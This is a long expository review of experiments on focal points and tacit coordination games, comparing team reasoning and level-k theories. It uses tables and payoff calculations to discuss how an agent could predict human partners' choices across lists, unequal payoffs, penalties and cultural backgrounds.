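Gneezy and Rottenstreich varied only the lists, not the population. Students at the University of California, San Diego, won $5 if they matched. Each player shuffled a set of cards before looking at them, so nobody could use the order. Some lists contained two American presidents and a Chinese city, and others contained photographs of three women and a man. Gneezy and Rottenstreich varied whether the presidents, cities and people were famous.

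Besides the pick, guess and coordinate treatments, the experiment had a search treatment. One participant first said which item seemed different from the others. Later participants won $5 if they and a partner both chose that item. This measured how easily people could find the odd one out when told to look for it.

The table gives the percentage of people who chose the odd one out, which is the city or the man, in each treatment:

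| List | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 48 | 46 | 64 | 87 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 40 | 51 | 38 | 92 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 27 | 16 | 22 | 80 |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 71 | 76 | 74 | 94 |
| Three unknown women, unknown man | 19 | 33 | 57 | 87 |
| Three famous women, famous man | 8 | 6 | 35 | 82 |
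| Three famous women, unknown man | 10 | 8 | 25 | 75 |
| Three unknown women, famous man | 57 | 71 | 90 | 86 |

When Lincoln and Washington replaced two obscure presidents among the options, the share of coordinators who chose Tianjin fell from 64% to 22%. The students and the procedure were the same, so this is good evidence that the options alone can change how people try to coordinate. The result supports that part of Bardsley and colleagues' explanation better than their questionnaire could.

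Some evidence casts doubt on a favourable view of people's judgement. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, people trying to coordinate matched no more often than chance, although 92% could find the odd one out when asked. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that people reason as a team about what is distinctive when none of the options is famous. When some are famous, people mostly try to predict each other's inclinations instead, even if this gives them no way to agree.

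With the four celebrities, coordinators matched less often because they did not all reason in the same way. About half of the guessers named the actress Jennifer Lawrence, and only 6% named the man, Zach Galifianakis. Among coordinators, 27% chose Lawrence and 35% chose Galifianakis. Two random coordinators would have matched 26% of the time, compared with 36% for two random guessers and 68% for two people in the search treatment. The coordinators would have matched more often if they had all chosen as the guessers did, or all as the people in the search treatment did.

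Fame and popularity usually go together, so Gneezy and Rottenstreich ran a small pilot with airlines, which the students neither liked nor disliked. In the search treatment, 82% chose jetBlue over American and United, but only 20% of coordinators did.

Another possible interpretation is that famous options come with more descriptions, so players who all ask "what should we do?" could still disagree about the answer. A team reasoner could pick Washington as "the first president" as readily as Shanghai as "the city". Coordinators' choices would then scatter much as the guesses did. The experiments show that people failed to use the odd one out, but not whether they had stopped thinking as a team.

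The results also don't fully explain the Amsterdam experiment. Mannheim was listed with four famous capitals, yet 44% of Dutch coordinators chose it, twice the share that chose Tianjin, which was listed with two famous presidents. Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggest that even more people would have chosen Mannheim from a list of obscure English towns. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the Dutch participants chose the odd one out so much more often than the Californians did. The cause could be the population, the lists or the earlier tasks.

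### Whether people carry a method from one task to the next

Gneezy and Rottenstreich's last experiment bears on the spillover conjecture. Students played seven rounds for $1 each, with a new partner every time, and after each round they saw how everyone in the session had chosen.

Some groups played the same list throughout: Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver. In the median session, the share of pairs that matched rose from 37% to 85%. The groups converged on whichever name had been most common at the start. They had not learned to look for the odd one out, and the share choosing Driver, the only man, fell from 22% to 13%.

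Other groups saw a different list in each round, such as Honda, Toyota and the Pacific Ocean, and saw the three actors only in the last round. Their median success rate was 42% in the first round and 34% in the last. About half of them chose the odd one out in rounds five and six, but only 30% chose Driver in the final round. This was slightly more than the 22% among people who saw the actors first, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

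If people strongly tended to carry a method from one task to the next, six similar lists should have had a larger effect than this. Spillover is still possible in the original experiments, because those participants may have had more consistent practice and numbers may be easier to sort than celebrities. An agent may therefore find a stranger who has played similar games no easier to match on a new list than one who has not.

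Thom and colleagues tested this more directly by giving people number tasks with no lists of words beforehand. Students in their laboratory experiment at a London university made twenty choices among cards like those in the running example, without learning the results. In some sets, team reasoning and a simple habit of choosing the odd one out lead to different choices. With 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1, for example, a team reasoner should pick a ten rather than the 1.

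Thom and colleagues then sorted the players into groups with similar choices. They also ran an online experiment with 629 British and American students, who made ten choices each. The groups were of similar size in both:

| Pattern of choices | Strangers in the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best option for the team | 46.4% | 40.4% |
| Highest payoff | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Lowest or odd payoff | 13.6% | 15.1% |

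A far larger share of people followed team reasoning here than in Nottingham, where eight of 44 did, so it is unlikely that British students simply don't reason this way. People who see number tasks on their own also seem to fall between the Amsterdam and Nottingham groups, as the spillover conjecture predicts. But the studies used different sets of cards and were years apart, so other explanations remain possible. A proper test would give half the participants one kind of word list and the other half the other kind, then give everyone the same numbers.

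These are also only patterns of choice. Thom and colleagues concede that level-k might produce all three if people imagine different kinds of level-0 player, although nobody had yet shown this with a formal model. But they also found that strangers who felt closer to their partner made more of the choices that team reasoning recommends, which level-k does not obviously explain. The correlation was weak, at 0.18 online and 0.25 in the laboratory, so closeness accounts for only about 3% and 6% of the variation between people.

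On three sets of cards with payoffs such as 10, 10, 10, 9, 8 and 8, between 39% and 49% of players chose the card with the unique payoff. If people chose the nine that often in the running example, an agent's expected payoff would be between 3.5 and 4.4 from choosing the nine and at most 2.0 from choosing a ten. So the agent should choose the nine even if nearly half the players go for the highest payoff.

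### Which changes of wording matter

Thom and colleagues also tried to make half of the online participants think as a team. This half read a passage full of "we" and "our", and their instructions called the other player "your partner". They also learned what they had in common with their partner, and shared the result of a lottery with them. The other half read the same passage with "they" and "their", and their instructions called the other player "the other person".

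Thom and colleagues detected no effect on people's choices from changing how the instructions described the other player. Out of ten choices, people in the "we" condition made an average of 4.82 that fitted team reasoning, and people in the "they" condition made 4.94. Changing the names of the options did have a large effect in San Diego. Bardsley and colleagues' conclusion about wording therefore shouldn't lead a designer to expect much from a friendlier introduction.

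The way options appear can matter even when there are only two and neither can be the odd one out. In *The Power of Focal Points is Strong*, Bodoff (2020) studied games in which one option had the more salient label and the other had the higher payoff. For example, two players earn 5 each if both choose "Blue" and 10 each if both choose "Green", but people tend to think of blue first. When players saw only the labels and payoffs, they went for the higher payoff, and the labels had almost no effect. When they also saw something the labels could refer to, such as an image, they mostly chose the label that suited it better, even if it paid less.

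A team reasoner should choose the higher payoff in both versions, as long as she can tell the options apart. Bodoff therefore thinks team reasoning has difficulty explaining the second result. Level-k can explain both results, but only if people imagine a level-0 partner who looks at payoffs in one version and at labels in the other. An agent that knows people use level-k would still need to predict which of these partners they imagine.

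### What an agent has to predict

An agent facing a new list must therefore predict how the list will make people think before it can predict what they will choose. The experiments suggest some cues. A single clear favourite, like Paris, attracts people even if another option is the odd one out. If all the options are obscure and one belongs to a different category, most people choose that one. If several are famous, people's choices vary, and no option gives the agent a good chance of matching them.

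Gneezy and Rottenstreich's figures show roughly how much this prediction helps. Suppose an agent had to match one random coordinator on each of their eight lists. On average, it would succeed 29% of the time by choosing at random, 47% by always choosing the most common guess, as a level-k agent might, and 51% by always choosing the odd one out. Even if it knew the most common choice on every list, it would succeed only 53% of the time.

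On these lists, an agent would gain only two or three percentage points by knowing exactly when people abandon the odd one out, because when they do, they rarely agree on anything else. But none of the eight lists had one clear favourite competing with a different odd one out, as Paris did with Calais. An agent that chose the odd one out there would have lost at least 22 percentage points. It is therefore most useful for an agent to recognise whether a list contains an option like Paris, which it has to judge by what the other person finds obvious. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, for instance, Lincoln led Washington by 49% to 35% in the San Diego guess treatment, but Washington led by 40% to 37% among coordinators.

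How often people choose a familiar option can depend on the other options in the list. Ford was the most common choice among Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe a 2017 experiment by Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden in which Ferrari was the most common choice among Ferrari, Ford, Mercedes, BMW and Honda. When people could name any car maker, the most common choice was Ford again. An agent that had learned only how often people choose "Ford" would have been wrong about the second list, where Ford was no longer the only ordinary make.

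## What people do when the payoffs change

In experiments, people often switch between fitting team reasoning and fitting level-k when the payoffs change, sometimes over a difference of a few cents. An agent that knows how people choose from a set of options may therefore mispredict their choices when the same options have different payoffs. In their plain forms, neither theory accounts for the switch, because each describes a single way of thinking that people apply to every set of payoffs. A designer who trusts either one would only recalculate its predictions for the new payoffs.

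### When a match pays one player more

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose X or Y and earn nothing unless they match. If every match pays them 5 each, both theories predict X, because people think of it first. Now suppose that matching on X pays Ann 5 and Bob 5.10, while matching on Y pays Ann 5.10 and Bob 5.

A team reasoner should still choose X, because either match pays the pair 10.10 in total and X still stands out. Ann gets 5 for certain if both players follow this plan and about 2.53 on average if both guess, so the missing ten cents should hardly matter to her.

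Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich proposed a version of level-k that predicts something else in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Their level-0 player leans towards the option that pays her more, and uses the label only to break ties. Suppose she chooses that option 60% of the time. The higher levels then reason as follows:

- A level-1 Ann expects Bob to choose X with probability 0.6. X is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to her and Y is worth 0.4 × 5.10 = 2.04, so she gives way and chooses X. A level-1 Bob gives way too and chooses Y, so they miss each other.
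- A level-2 Ann expects Bob to give way, so she holds out for Y. A level-2 Bob holds out for X, and they miss each other again.

Two players match only if one gives way and the other holds out. If a share *a* of the players in each role give way, two players match with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). This is at most 1/2, so on this account people who reason about each other match no more often than people who toss coins.

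Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated the original games with 142 students at two German universities. The table gives the chance that a random player in Ann's role and a random player in Bob's role choose the same option:

| Payoffs to Ann and Bob for matching on X | Payoffs for matching on Y | Original experiment | German experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
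| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5 and 5.10 | 5.10 and 5 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 46% | 49% |
| 5 and 10 | 10 and 5 | 47% | 50% |

A 2% difference in payoffs removed most of the label's benefit. In the original experiment, people with slightly unequal payoffs did clearly worse than chance. If both roles behaved alike, a coordination rate of 38% means that either about three quarters of the players gave way or about three quarters held out.

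Level-k can also explain why the size of the payoff difference matters. Ann gives way only if she thinks Bob is likely enough to choose X. That probability must be above about 50.5% (5.10/10.10) in the slightly unequal game, 55% when the payoffs are 5 and 6, and 67% when they are 5 and 10. If level-0 players choose their own higher payoff 60% of the time, level-1 players give way in the first two games and hold out in the third.

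An agent would match far fewer people in the unequal games than in the equal one. By choosing X in the equal game, it would have matched 137 of the 142 German students, or 96%. In the unequal games, its best choice was whichever option paid the other person more, which would have matched only 53% to 61% of them.

An agent that maximises its own payoff can also leave the two players with less between them. Suppose it has Ann's role in the game with payoffs of 5 and 10. If it gives way, it matches 59% of people and earns 2.95 on average. If it holds out, it matches 41% and earns 4.09. But each match is worth 15 to the pair, so the pair earns 8.9 on average when the agent gives way and 6.1 when it holds out.

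Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that people matched on the salient label more often as the stakes rose, but only when the payoffs were equal. With unequal payoffs, the match rate stayed close to what level-k predicts. Neither team reasoning nor level-k in its plain form explains why higher stakes helped when payoffs were equal, since multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change how the options compare.

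### What players wrote while deciding

Choices alone don't show why people stopped using the label. Van Elten and Penczynski therefore gave each student a teammate. Each student wrote a suggested choice and the reasons for it before seeing the teammate's message. The computer later picked one of the two teammates' final decisions at random, and the message was a student's only chance to influence the other's. Three research assistants sorted the 851 messages by kind of reasoning.

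In the equal X-Y game, students proposed using a label to coordinate in 47 of 105 messages. In the three unequal games, they did so in only 15 of 322. They also changed their assumptions about an unthinking, or level-0, player. In the equal game, 56 messages went at least one step beyond level-0, and in 48 of them the students assumed that such a player would be drawn to X. In the unequal games, 275 messages went that far, and in 214 of them the students assumed that she would go for her own higher payoff.

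For example, one student in Bob's role argued that 4 cents was small enough to give up, that the other side would think so too, and that his side could therefore take the option it preferred. This is level-2 reasoning, and it fails if the other side reasons the same way.

The messages strongly support level-k as an account of the games with unequal payoffs, but they give weaker support to team reasoning as an account of the game with equal payoffs. Van Elten and Penczynski counted a message as team reasoning if the writer looked for a rule that would bring both sides to the same option. They found only two possible cases in which a writer turned from asking what the others would do to asking what "we" should do. People can evidently look for a shared rule without thinking of themselves and a stranger as one group. This distinction matters to a designer who hopes to improve matching by creating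 a feeling of partnership, though an agent that only needs to predict "X" can ignore it.

The sorting involved some judgement. Two of the assistants agreed on 60% of their first classifications, and on 82% after seeing each other's. Students left 21% to 30% of the messages blank, depending on the game, but those who wrote nothing made similar choices to those who wrote something.

### When there is a fair alternative

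Ann and Bob had no option that treated them equally. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) added a third option and varied the payoffs across 18 games. The players were 126 students at the University of Trento in Italy. Each saw three circles with text such as "You get 10, the other gets 9", and both players had to choose the same circle to earn anything. In every game, two circles had mirrored payoffs, so if one paid 10 and 9, the other paid 9 and 10.

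In the game where the mirrored circles pay 10 and 9 or 9 and 10, the third circle pays 9 to each player. Two players who choose between the mirrored circles at random match half the time and earn 9.5/2 = 4.75 each on average. If both choose the third circle, each earns 9, so a team reasoner chooses it.

A level-1 player, who expects a random partner, values the circle that pays her 10 at 10/3, or about 3.33, and each of the others at 3, so she chooses the 10. A level-2 player expects her partner to reason this way, so she chooses the circle that pays her partner 10. Higher levels alternate between these two circles, and no player at level 1 or above chooses the third.

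The table shows nine of the games. Team reasoning predicts that players will choose the third circle in all nine. Level-k with a random level-0 predicts that no players above level-0 will choose it in the first seven, and that half of them will in the last two.

| Mirrored circles | Third circle | Share who chose the third |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 (both circles) | 9 and 9 | 13.5% |
| 10 and 9, 9 and 10 | 9 and 9 | 69.0% |
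| 10 and 9, 9 and 10 | 9 and 8 | 5.6% |
| 10 and 9, 9 and 10 | 8 and 8 | 43.7% |
| 10 and 9, 9 and 10 | 8 and 7 | 1.6% |
| 11 and 9, 9 and 11 | 10 and 10 | 88.9% |
| 12 and 9, 9 and 12 | 11 and 10 | 69.0% |
| 11 and 10, 10 and 11 | 12 and 9 | 19.8% |
| 10 and 10 (both circles) | 11 and 9 | 17.5% |

The game in the top row is almost the same as the running example, with two tens and a nine. Only 13.5% of people chose the third circle, the nine. When the researchers took 1 from one player's payoff in each of the mirrored circles and left the third unchanged, the share choosing the third rose to 69%. When they also took 1 from one player's payoff in the third circle, that share fell to 5.6%.

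These changes would reverse an agent's best choice. With two tens and a nine, an agent earns about 4.3 on average by choosing a ten and 1.2 by choosing the nine. With mirrored circles of 10 and 9, it earns about 6.2 by choosing the third circle and less than 2 by choosing either of the others.

Unlike the players in the running example, the Trento students all saw the circles in the same places, so they could have tried to match on "the left one", but few did. In the layout with the clearest bias, two people who both avoided the third circle would have matched 53% of the time. A ten would have been worth more than the nine only if about 95% of players had agreed on which ten stood out.

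Faillo and colleagues expected an equal split in the third circle to encourage team reasoning, and the data strongly supported this. The data also supported their expectation that people would avoid the third circle if both mirrored circles paid each player at least as much and one player more. The third circle is still the pair's best plan in that case, because the players can't agree on which mirrored circle to choose, but people have to notice that difficulty first. Support was mixed for the idea that equal splits in the mirrored circles discourage team reasoning. The share choosing the third circle moved as predicted in three of five direct comparisons, and significantly in the opposite direction in the other two.

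A defender of level-k could explain a level-1 player's choice of the 9-and-9 circle by a dislike of unequal outcomes, but only if that dislike were so strong that she preferred 9 for each player to 10 for herself and 9 for the other. She would in effect be willing to give up money, with no gain to the other player, to avoid being ahead.

Team reasoning has a better defence, which is that many people may look for the best outcome for the pair without noticing that they have no way to make sure they choose the same ten. More careful team reasoners would then avoid the nine too, because they expect to meet such partners. Faillo and colleagues accept that a mixture of naive and careful team reasoners could produce the main patterns in their data. This mixture would not explain why slightly unequal payoffs stop people from using an obvious label, because a player who can use the label when payoffs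 are equal should also be able to use it when they are slightly unequal.

Faillo and colleagues found that choices varied mainly with the game. Individuals differed somewhat, but they did not divide clearly into team reasoners and level-k players, except perhaps for a small group, under 10%, who always chose as team reasoners would. Most students' choices fit one theory in some games and the other in the rest. An agent facing a stranger therefore learns more from the payoffs, which it can see, than it would from knowing whether the stranger is a team reasoner or a level-k player.

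### Whether hiding the payoffs helps

If unequal payoffs distract people from a useful label, hiding the payoffs might help. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 118 people at the University of East Anglia in England. A screen showed a table with two discs on it and a player at each side, and the players claimed discs without talking. A player earned the value of what she claimed, provided the other player had not claimed the same disc. When one disc lay nearer to each player, the obvious rule was for each to take the nearer one.

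When both discs were worth £10 to each player, two random players succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% when the discs were equally far from both players, so the rule helped. When one disc was worth £10 and the other £11, and both players preferred the same disc, the success rate fell to 58%, and to 52% when the two values were further apart.

Isoni and colleagues expected people to return to the rule if they could not see the conflict. If each player knew only what the discs were worth to herself, a team reasoner should ignore that knowledge, because she can't share it with her partner. A level-k player should use it and claim her more valuable disc. Two players who always did this would succeed half the time, since each player's values were independent of the other's.

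The actual success rates were 52% and 51%, no better than when both players saw everything. When the values were £10 and £11, 66% of the players who claimed one disc took the one worth more to them, and 82% did when the gap was wider. If an agent hides its payoffs from a person, she may therefore have only her own to think about, and she will probably act on them.

People did better when nobody knew which disc was worth more to whom, succeeding 64% of the time with the small difference and 62% with the large one. They had no payoff information on which to base a choice, so both theories wrongly predicted the same success as with equal discs. Isoni and colleagues' model, in which players switch between the two kinds of reasoning, also failed to predict this. Just knowing that the discs had different values seems to have stopped some people from using the obvious rule.

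A misleading label can also make coordination harder when the players' interests agree. In one version, both players earned £11 if each took the disc further away, and £10 if each took the nearer one. Team reasoning and level-k both predict that players will choose the £11 option. Yet people succeeded only 56% of the time, compared with 66% when neither disc was nearer and 79% when the nearer disc was worth £11.

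### When a failed match costs money

In all these games, a failed match pays nothing, but in Bardsley and Ule's number game it carries a penalty. Two players each name a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount, and if they differ, each loses the larger of the two. Team reasoners name 10, while a level-1 player, who expects the partner to choose at random, names 2 or 3.

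If she names *i*, she wins *i* with probability 1/10. She loses *i* against each of the *i* − 1 smaller numbers, and loses the partner's number if it is larger. Her expected payoff is therefore

[*i* − *i*(*i* − 1) − ((*i* + 1) + … + 10)] / 10

For *i* = 2 this is (2 − 2 − 52)/10 = −5.2, and for *i* = 3 it is (3 − 6 − 49)/10 = −5.2. Naming 1 gives −5.3, and naming 10 gives (10 − 90)/10 = −8. Players at higher levels should name 2 or 3 as well.

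Of the 44 people who played in Amsterdam, 64% named 10 and 7% named 2 or 3. An agent that named 10 against these people would have won 10 about 64% of the time and lost 10 otherwise, for an average gain of about 2.7. An agent that relied on level-k and named 2 or 3 would have lost more than 7 on average, mostly from being paired with people who named 10.

Bardsley and Ule also had the same people play a version in which a computer chose their partner's number at random. Only 14% named 10 in this version, and 68% changed their number between the two versions. Participants evidently did not expect a person choosing freely to choose at random. They also responded badly to play they knew was random. Their most common choice was 1, which is never the best response to a random partner, and only 11% named 2 or 3.

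The result counts mainly against versions of level-k in which the level-0 player chooses at random. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich proposed a level-0 player who favours high payoffs. If she considers only the payoff from a match, she names 10, and so do players at every higher level.

Bardsley and Ule then made the best match harder to find, expecting people to have more doubts about their partners. They used three new versions of the game, with between 28 and 32 players in each:

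- In the easiest, matching on a prime number paid its full value and matching on any other number paid half, so the best match was 7.
- In the next, only the answer to 8!/7! paid its full value. The exclamation mark stands for multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so the answer is 8.
- In the hardest, the best match was the solution of 9ˣ = 59,049, which is 5. It paid 5, and every other match paid 4.

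About half the players in each version chose the best match, so 10 did not attract players in the first experiment just because it is a round number or the last on the list. The choices that level-k predicts when level-0 players choose at random made up 7%, 4% and 25% of answers. People showed some sign of caution with a human partner who could choose freely, tending to name lower numbers than they did with a computer that was certain to choose the pair's best number. Of the 35 who changed their answer between these conditions, 26 named the lower number with the human partner. But 83% of those who found the right number for the computer also named it with a person.

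Predicting correctly half the time is not enough to gain on average when the penalty for failure is large. An agent that chose the best match would have lost an average of between about 0.1 and 1.4 in each of the harder versions. Choosing a low number would have lost more, so the agent should still follow team reasoning if it has to play. If it can decline, it should do so unless it expects well over half of people to solve the problem.

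### Acting as if the partner can see the choice coming

Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2013) propose another theory that, like team reasoning, leads to 10 in the number game. It is called strong Stackelberg reasoning, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and another responds. A player acts as though her partner could anticipate her choice and respond to it in the best way, and she picks the option that would then pay her most. In the number game, she imagines that her partner will follow her to any number she names, so she names 10. In the small Hi-Lo game, she chooses Hi for the same reason.

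In strong Stackelberg reasoning, each player still asks, "What is best for me?", but reaches one answer where ordinary best-response reasoning allows several. Each player assumes the partner will respond as if they could see the choice, which is odd because they can't. Colman and colleagues propose the theory for games of common interest. It needs that limit because in the games with Ann and Bob, Ann would choose Y expecting Bob to follow, Bob would choose X expecting Ann to follow, and they would always fail to coordinate. In games of common interest, strong Stackelberg reasoning and team reasoning usually lead to the same choice, so an agent seldom has to decide between them.

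Colman and colleagues tested these theories with larger payoff tables, in which each player has three or four options and the best outcome is harder to see. Faillo and colleagues interpret the results as some evidence of team reasoning, but they think many people chose at random or like level-1 players, who take the option with the highest average payoff. They suspect that the tables were too demanding. The harder number games involved difficult arithmetic, but players had to find only one number, and about half of them did. When a player has to compare many outcomes at once, an agent should probably give more weight to the level-1 choice.

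### When people have grown used to a choice

Suppose two people have often played the small Hi-Lo game with X as Hi. The payoffs then swap, so that matching on Y is worth 2 and matching on X is worth 1. A team reasoner switches to Y at once if she is sure that her partner has noticed the change. So does a level-1 player who expects a level-0 partner to choose at random. Neither theory, in its basic form, includes any effect of habit.

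Level-k can accommodate people who keep choosing X after Y starts to pay more, if the unthinking level-0 player repeats her usual choice. Suppose she stays with X with probability *p*. For a level-1 player, X is then worth *p* and Y is worth 2(1 − *p*), so the level-1 player also chooses X if *p* is above 2/3. Players at all higher levels then do the same, and the pair keeps earning 1 when it could earn 2. A team reasoner who doubts that her partner has noticed the change faces the same comparison.

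The threshold depends on how much the payoffs have changed. If Y now pays 10 and X pays 1, a player should stay with X only if the probability that her partner will too is above 10/11, or about 91%. If Y pays 5.10 and X pays 5, a probability above 50.5% is enough. An agent should therefore follow the new payoffs after a large change and people's existing habits after a small one.

The experiments with unequal payoffs are a limited test of habit, because people played many games in a row. In a third of van Elten and Penczynski's sessions, the students played an equal game of each kind before any unequal ones. Over the whole session, these students were about nine percentage points more likely than the others to assume that an unthinking player would be drawn to the salient label, but they did not differ detectably in their level of reasoning or use of team reasoning. Faillo and colleagues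 found no trend over 18 games in how often people chose the third circle. Isoni and colleagues found almost no trend over 30 rounds.

None of these players learned the results until the end, so they couldn't form a habit from choices that had worked. Feedback seems to matter, since Gneezy and Rottenstreich's groups converged on an early favourite when they saw each round's results. Isoni and colleagues mention an experiment by Marina Agranov and Andrew Schotter in which players with only rough information about payoffs learned from repeated play to match on the salient label. Someone who has succeeded with a choice many times is therefore more likely to keep it after the payoffs change than someone who has only made it often. An agent that has just met a person can't tell whether their usual choice has succeeded or has only been repeated.

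### Predicting which theory will fit

When payoffs are unequal, it helps an agent to know whether one option splits the payoff more equally than the others. Team reasoning and level-k made opposite predictions in nine of Faillo and colleagues' 18 games. People chose the third circle more often than chance in the four of those nine where it split the payoff more equally than the mirrored circles did, and in none of the other five.

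An agent that always chose the third circle in those nine games would have matched 35% of people on average, and one that always picked a mirrored circle at random would have matched 32%. An agent that chose the third circle only when it was the more equal one would have matched 55%, but that figure overstates the rule's accuracy because the rule was tested on the same data that suggested it.

The rule also fits results that Faillo and colleagues report from other experiments. In games by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, players had to choose the same slice of a pie cut into three, and the third slice had its own colour. When one of the other slices paid the two players 6 and 5, the other paid them 5 and 6, and the third paid them 5 each, 90% chose the third. When the other two paid 10 and 5 and 5 and 10, 83% still chose the third. But when the other two paid 6 and 7 and 7 and 6, and the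 third paid 7 and 5, only 7% chose the third. Van Elten and Penczynski's students chose it 18% of the time in the same game.

So unequal shares favour team reasoning if the players have a fairer option to meet on, and level-k if they don't. It is harder to predict whether players will choose an option that is fair but worse for both of them than the alternatives. In Trento, 44% chose 8 each over circles that paid one player 10 and the other 9. In an experiment by Zoë Bett, Anders Poulsen and Odile Poulsen, 78% chose 5 each over options that paid one player 6 and the other 7. Losses from failing to coordinate favour team reasoning over level-k with a random level-0, as long as one outcome is clearly best for both players. Changing the payoffs after long practice favours neither theory unless the designer adds an assumption about habit.

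All these players were dividing money with another person. If someone playing with a machine believes that points mean nothing to it, she sees a choice between 10 and 9, 9 and 10, and 9 and 9 (her payoff first) as a choice between 10, 9 and 9. She then has no reason to prefer the equal split and may well choose the option that gives her 10. An agent that knew this could choose the same option and still earn 9, as much as it would from the equal split.

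## What an agent must know about its partner's background

An agent can see the payoffs and the labels, but it usually knows little about its partner. Level-k and team reasoning both make up for this with assumptions, and each requires different facts about the partner.

An agent that uses level-k to model its partner must know which option the partner thinks an unthinking player would choose. In a one-shot matching game with a salient option, the agent needs to know nothing else, because players at every level above zero make the same choice. Depth of reasoning matters when the players want different outcomes, since a level-1 player may concede when a level-2 player would insist on their preferred outcome.

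An agent that uses team reasoning can mostly ignore the person's tastes, but it needs to know how she describes the options and whether she thinks of herself and the agent as a group. Her description is easy to predict when the options differ only in their payoffs, because anyone who can read the four cards can see that there is only one nine. When the options are names or pictures, predicting her description can require as much knowledge of her background as level-k does.

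### How people correct for being unlike others

Suppose a mature student must choose one of the years 1950, 1960, 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. If she can pick any year she likes, she may pick 1960 because she was born then. If she has to guess what another student picked, or try to match another student, she names 2000 because she knows that most students are much younger. Two mature students who reason this way will match on 2000, although neither would have picked it for herself.

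She can only make this correction if she knows roughly how old the other students are. If she knows only that her partner is somebody online, level-k gives her little basis for choosing a year. A team reasoner could still choose 2000 because it is the only year on the list that begins with a 2. She would fail to coordinate if her partner chose 1950 because it is first on the list, so she needs to know how her partner would describe the years rather than how old her partner is.

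Knowing that a partner has a different background doesn't always tell a person what to do. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) gives the example of an American and a British driver who approach each other and must each choose a side of the road. If neither knows the other's nationality, each follows the habit of their own country and they fail to coordinate. If both know, neither habit is the obvious choice any more. In the paper's model, they can then coordinate if each strongly prefers their own side and they agree on which of them is the more sophisticated thinker. A person who learns that her partner is an AI agent may also find that her usual choice no longer seems obvious.

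People often don't correct enough for how their partner differs from them. In the laboratory experiment by Thom and colleagues, 89% of the players who said they always went for the highest payoff expected their partner to do the same. Of those who said they chose the payoff that stood out, 66% expected their partner to choose that way too. But the two partners reported the same strategy in only 39% of pairs of friends and 50% of pairs of strangers.

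### Students, tax officials and players in different countries

Most evidence for both theories comes from university students. *Theories of reasoning and focal point play with a matched non-student sample* (Dai, Zheng and Zizzo, 2020) compared 42 students at Renmin University in Beijing with 62 Chinese tax officials attending a training course there. Each player saw a pie with three slices and earned money only by choosing the same slice as a partner. The computer rotated the pie at random for each player, so players could not coordinate by position.

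In all four games, team reasoning predicts the third slice, and level-k predicts one of the other two. The table gives payoffs in yuan and the share of each group that chose the third slice:

| Other two slices | Third slice | Tax officials | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 (both slices) | 90 and 80 | 18% | 19% |
| 100 and 90, 90 and 100 | 80 and 70 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 and 100 (both slices) | 90 and 90 | 21% | 26% |
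| 100 and 90, 90 and 100 | 80 and 80 | 24% | 48% |

The groups behaved much alike except in the last game, where the third slice was the only equal split. There, the Chinese officials differed from the Beijing students, who resembled the Italian students in Trento. In a game whose payoffs had the same proportions, 44% of the Trento students chose the equal split.

That difference would reverse an agent's best choice. With a student as its partner, an agent that picks the equal slice earns 0.48 × 80 = 38 yuan on average, and one that picks among the other slices at random earns about 25. With an official, the equal slice earns 19 yuan on average and a random pick among the others earns 36.

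The evidence for the difference is moderate. If the two groups were alike, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 77 comparisons, and Dai and colleagues made four. The researchers suggest that the officials may have worried about how colleagues would see someone who gave up money for equality. Age does not seem to explain the difference, since it had no effect among the officials. The researchers chose officials because their education and social background resemble those of Renmin students, many of whom go on to such jobs. People who have less in common with the students could differ from them more.

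Evidence on depth of reasoning is also mixed. Dai and colleagues cite one study of guessing contests in which students reasoned through more steps than other people, though the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for age. Another study found that both groups reasoned to a similar depth.

Differences between countries can cost players money. *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (Jackson and Xing, 2014) reports online experiments with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. The players could coordinate on either of two outcomes with very unequal payoffs, or on a third with equal payoffs and a slightly lower total. Players in India chose the unequal outcomes more often, and players in the United States favoured the equal one. Players in India also responded more strongly when the experimenters prompted people to choose an unequal outcome.

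People predicted the choices of others from their own population more accurately, and they coordinated more often and earned more with partners from it. Both theories are consistent with this result. Indian and American team reasoners may disagree about whether a higher total or an equal split is best for "us", and level-k players from the two countries may have different expectations of what an unthinking partner would do. An agent that relies on either theory would therefore benefit from knowing where its partner comes from.

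In games without conflicting interests, two populations can be equally good at coordinating and still do it differently. Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020), in *Collectivism-individualism*, gave 93 Israeli and 95 Chinese students boards with several circles and two squares. Each player assigned every circle to a square, and two players scored if all their assignments agreed. Three rules can help:

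- Closeness: assign each circle to the nearest square.
- Accession: keep circles that lie close together in the same group.
- Equality: give each square the same number of circles.

Over ten boards, two random Israelis matched 52.07% of the time and two random Chinese players 52.04%, but the two groups differed widely on some boards. On a board where one circle lay exactly halfway between the squares, the Chinese players matched 48% of the time and the Israelis 34%. On a symmetrical board where none of the three rules helped, the Israelis matched 74% of the time, while the Chinese players did no better than chance, at 49%.

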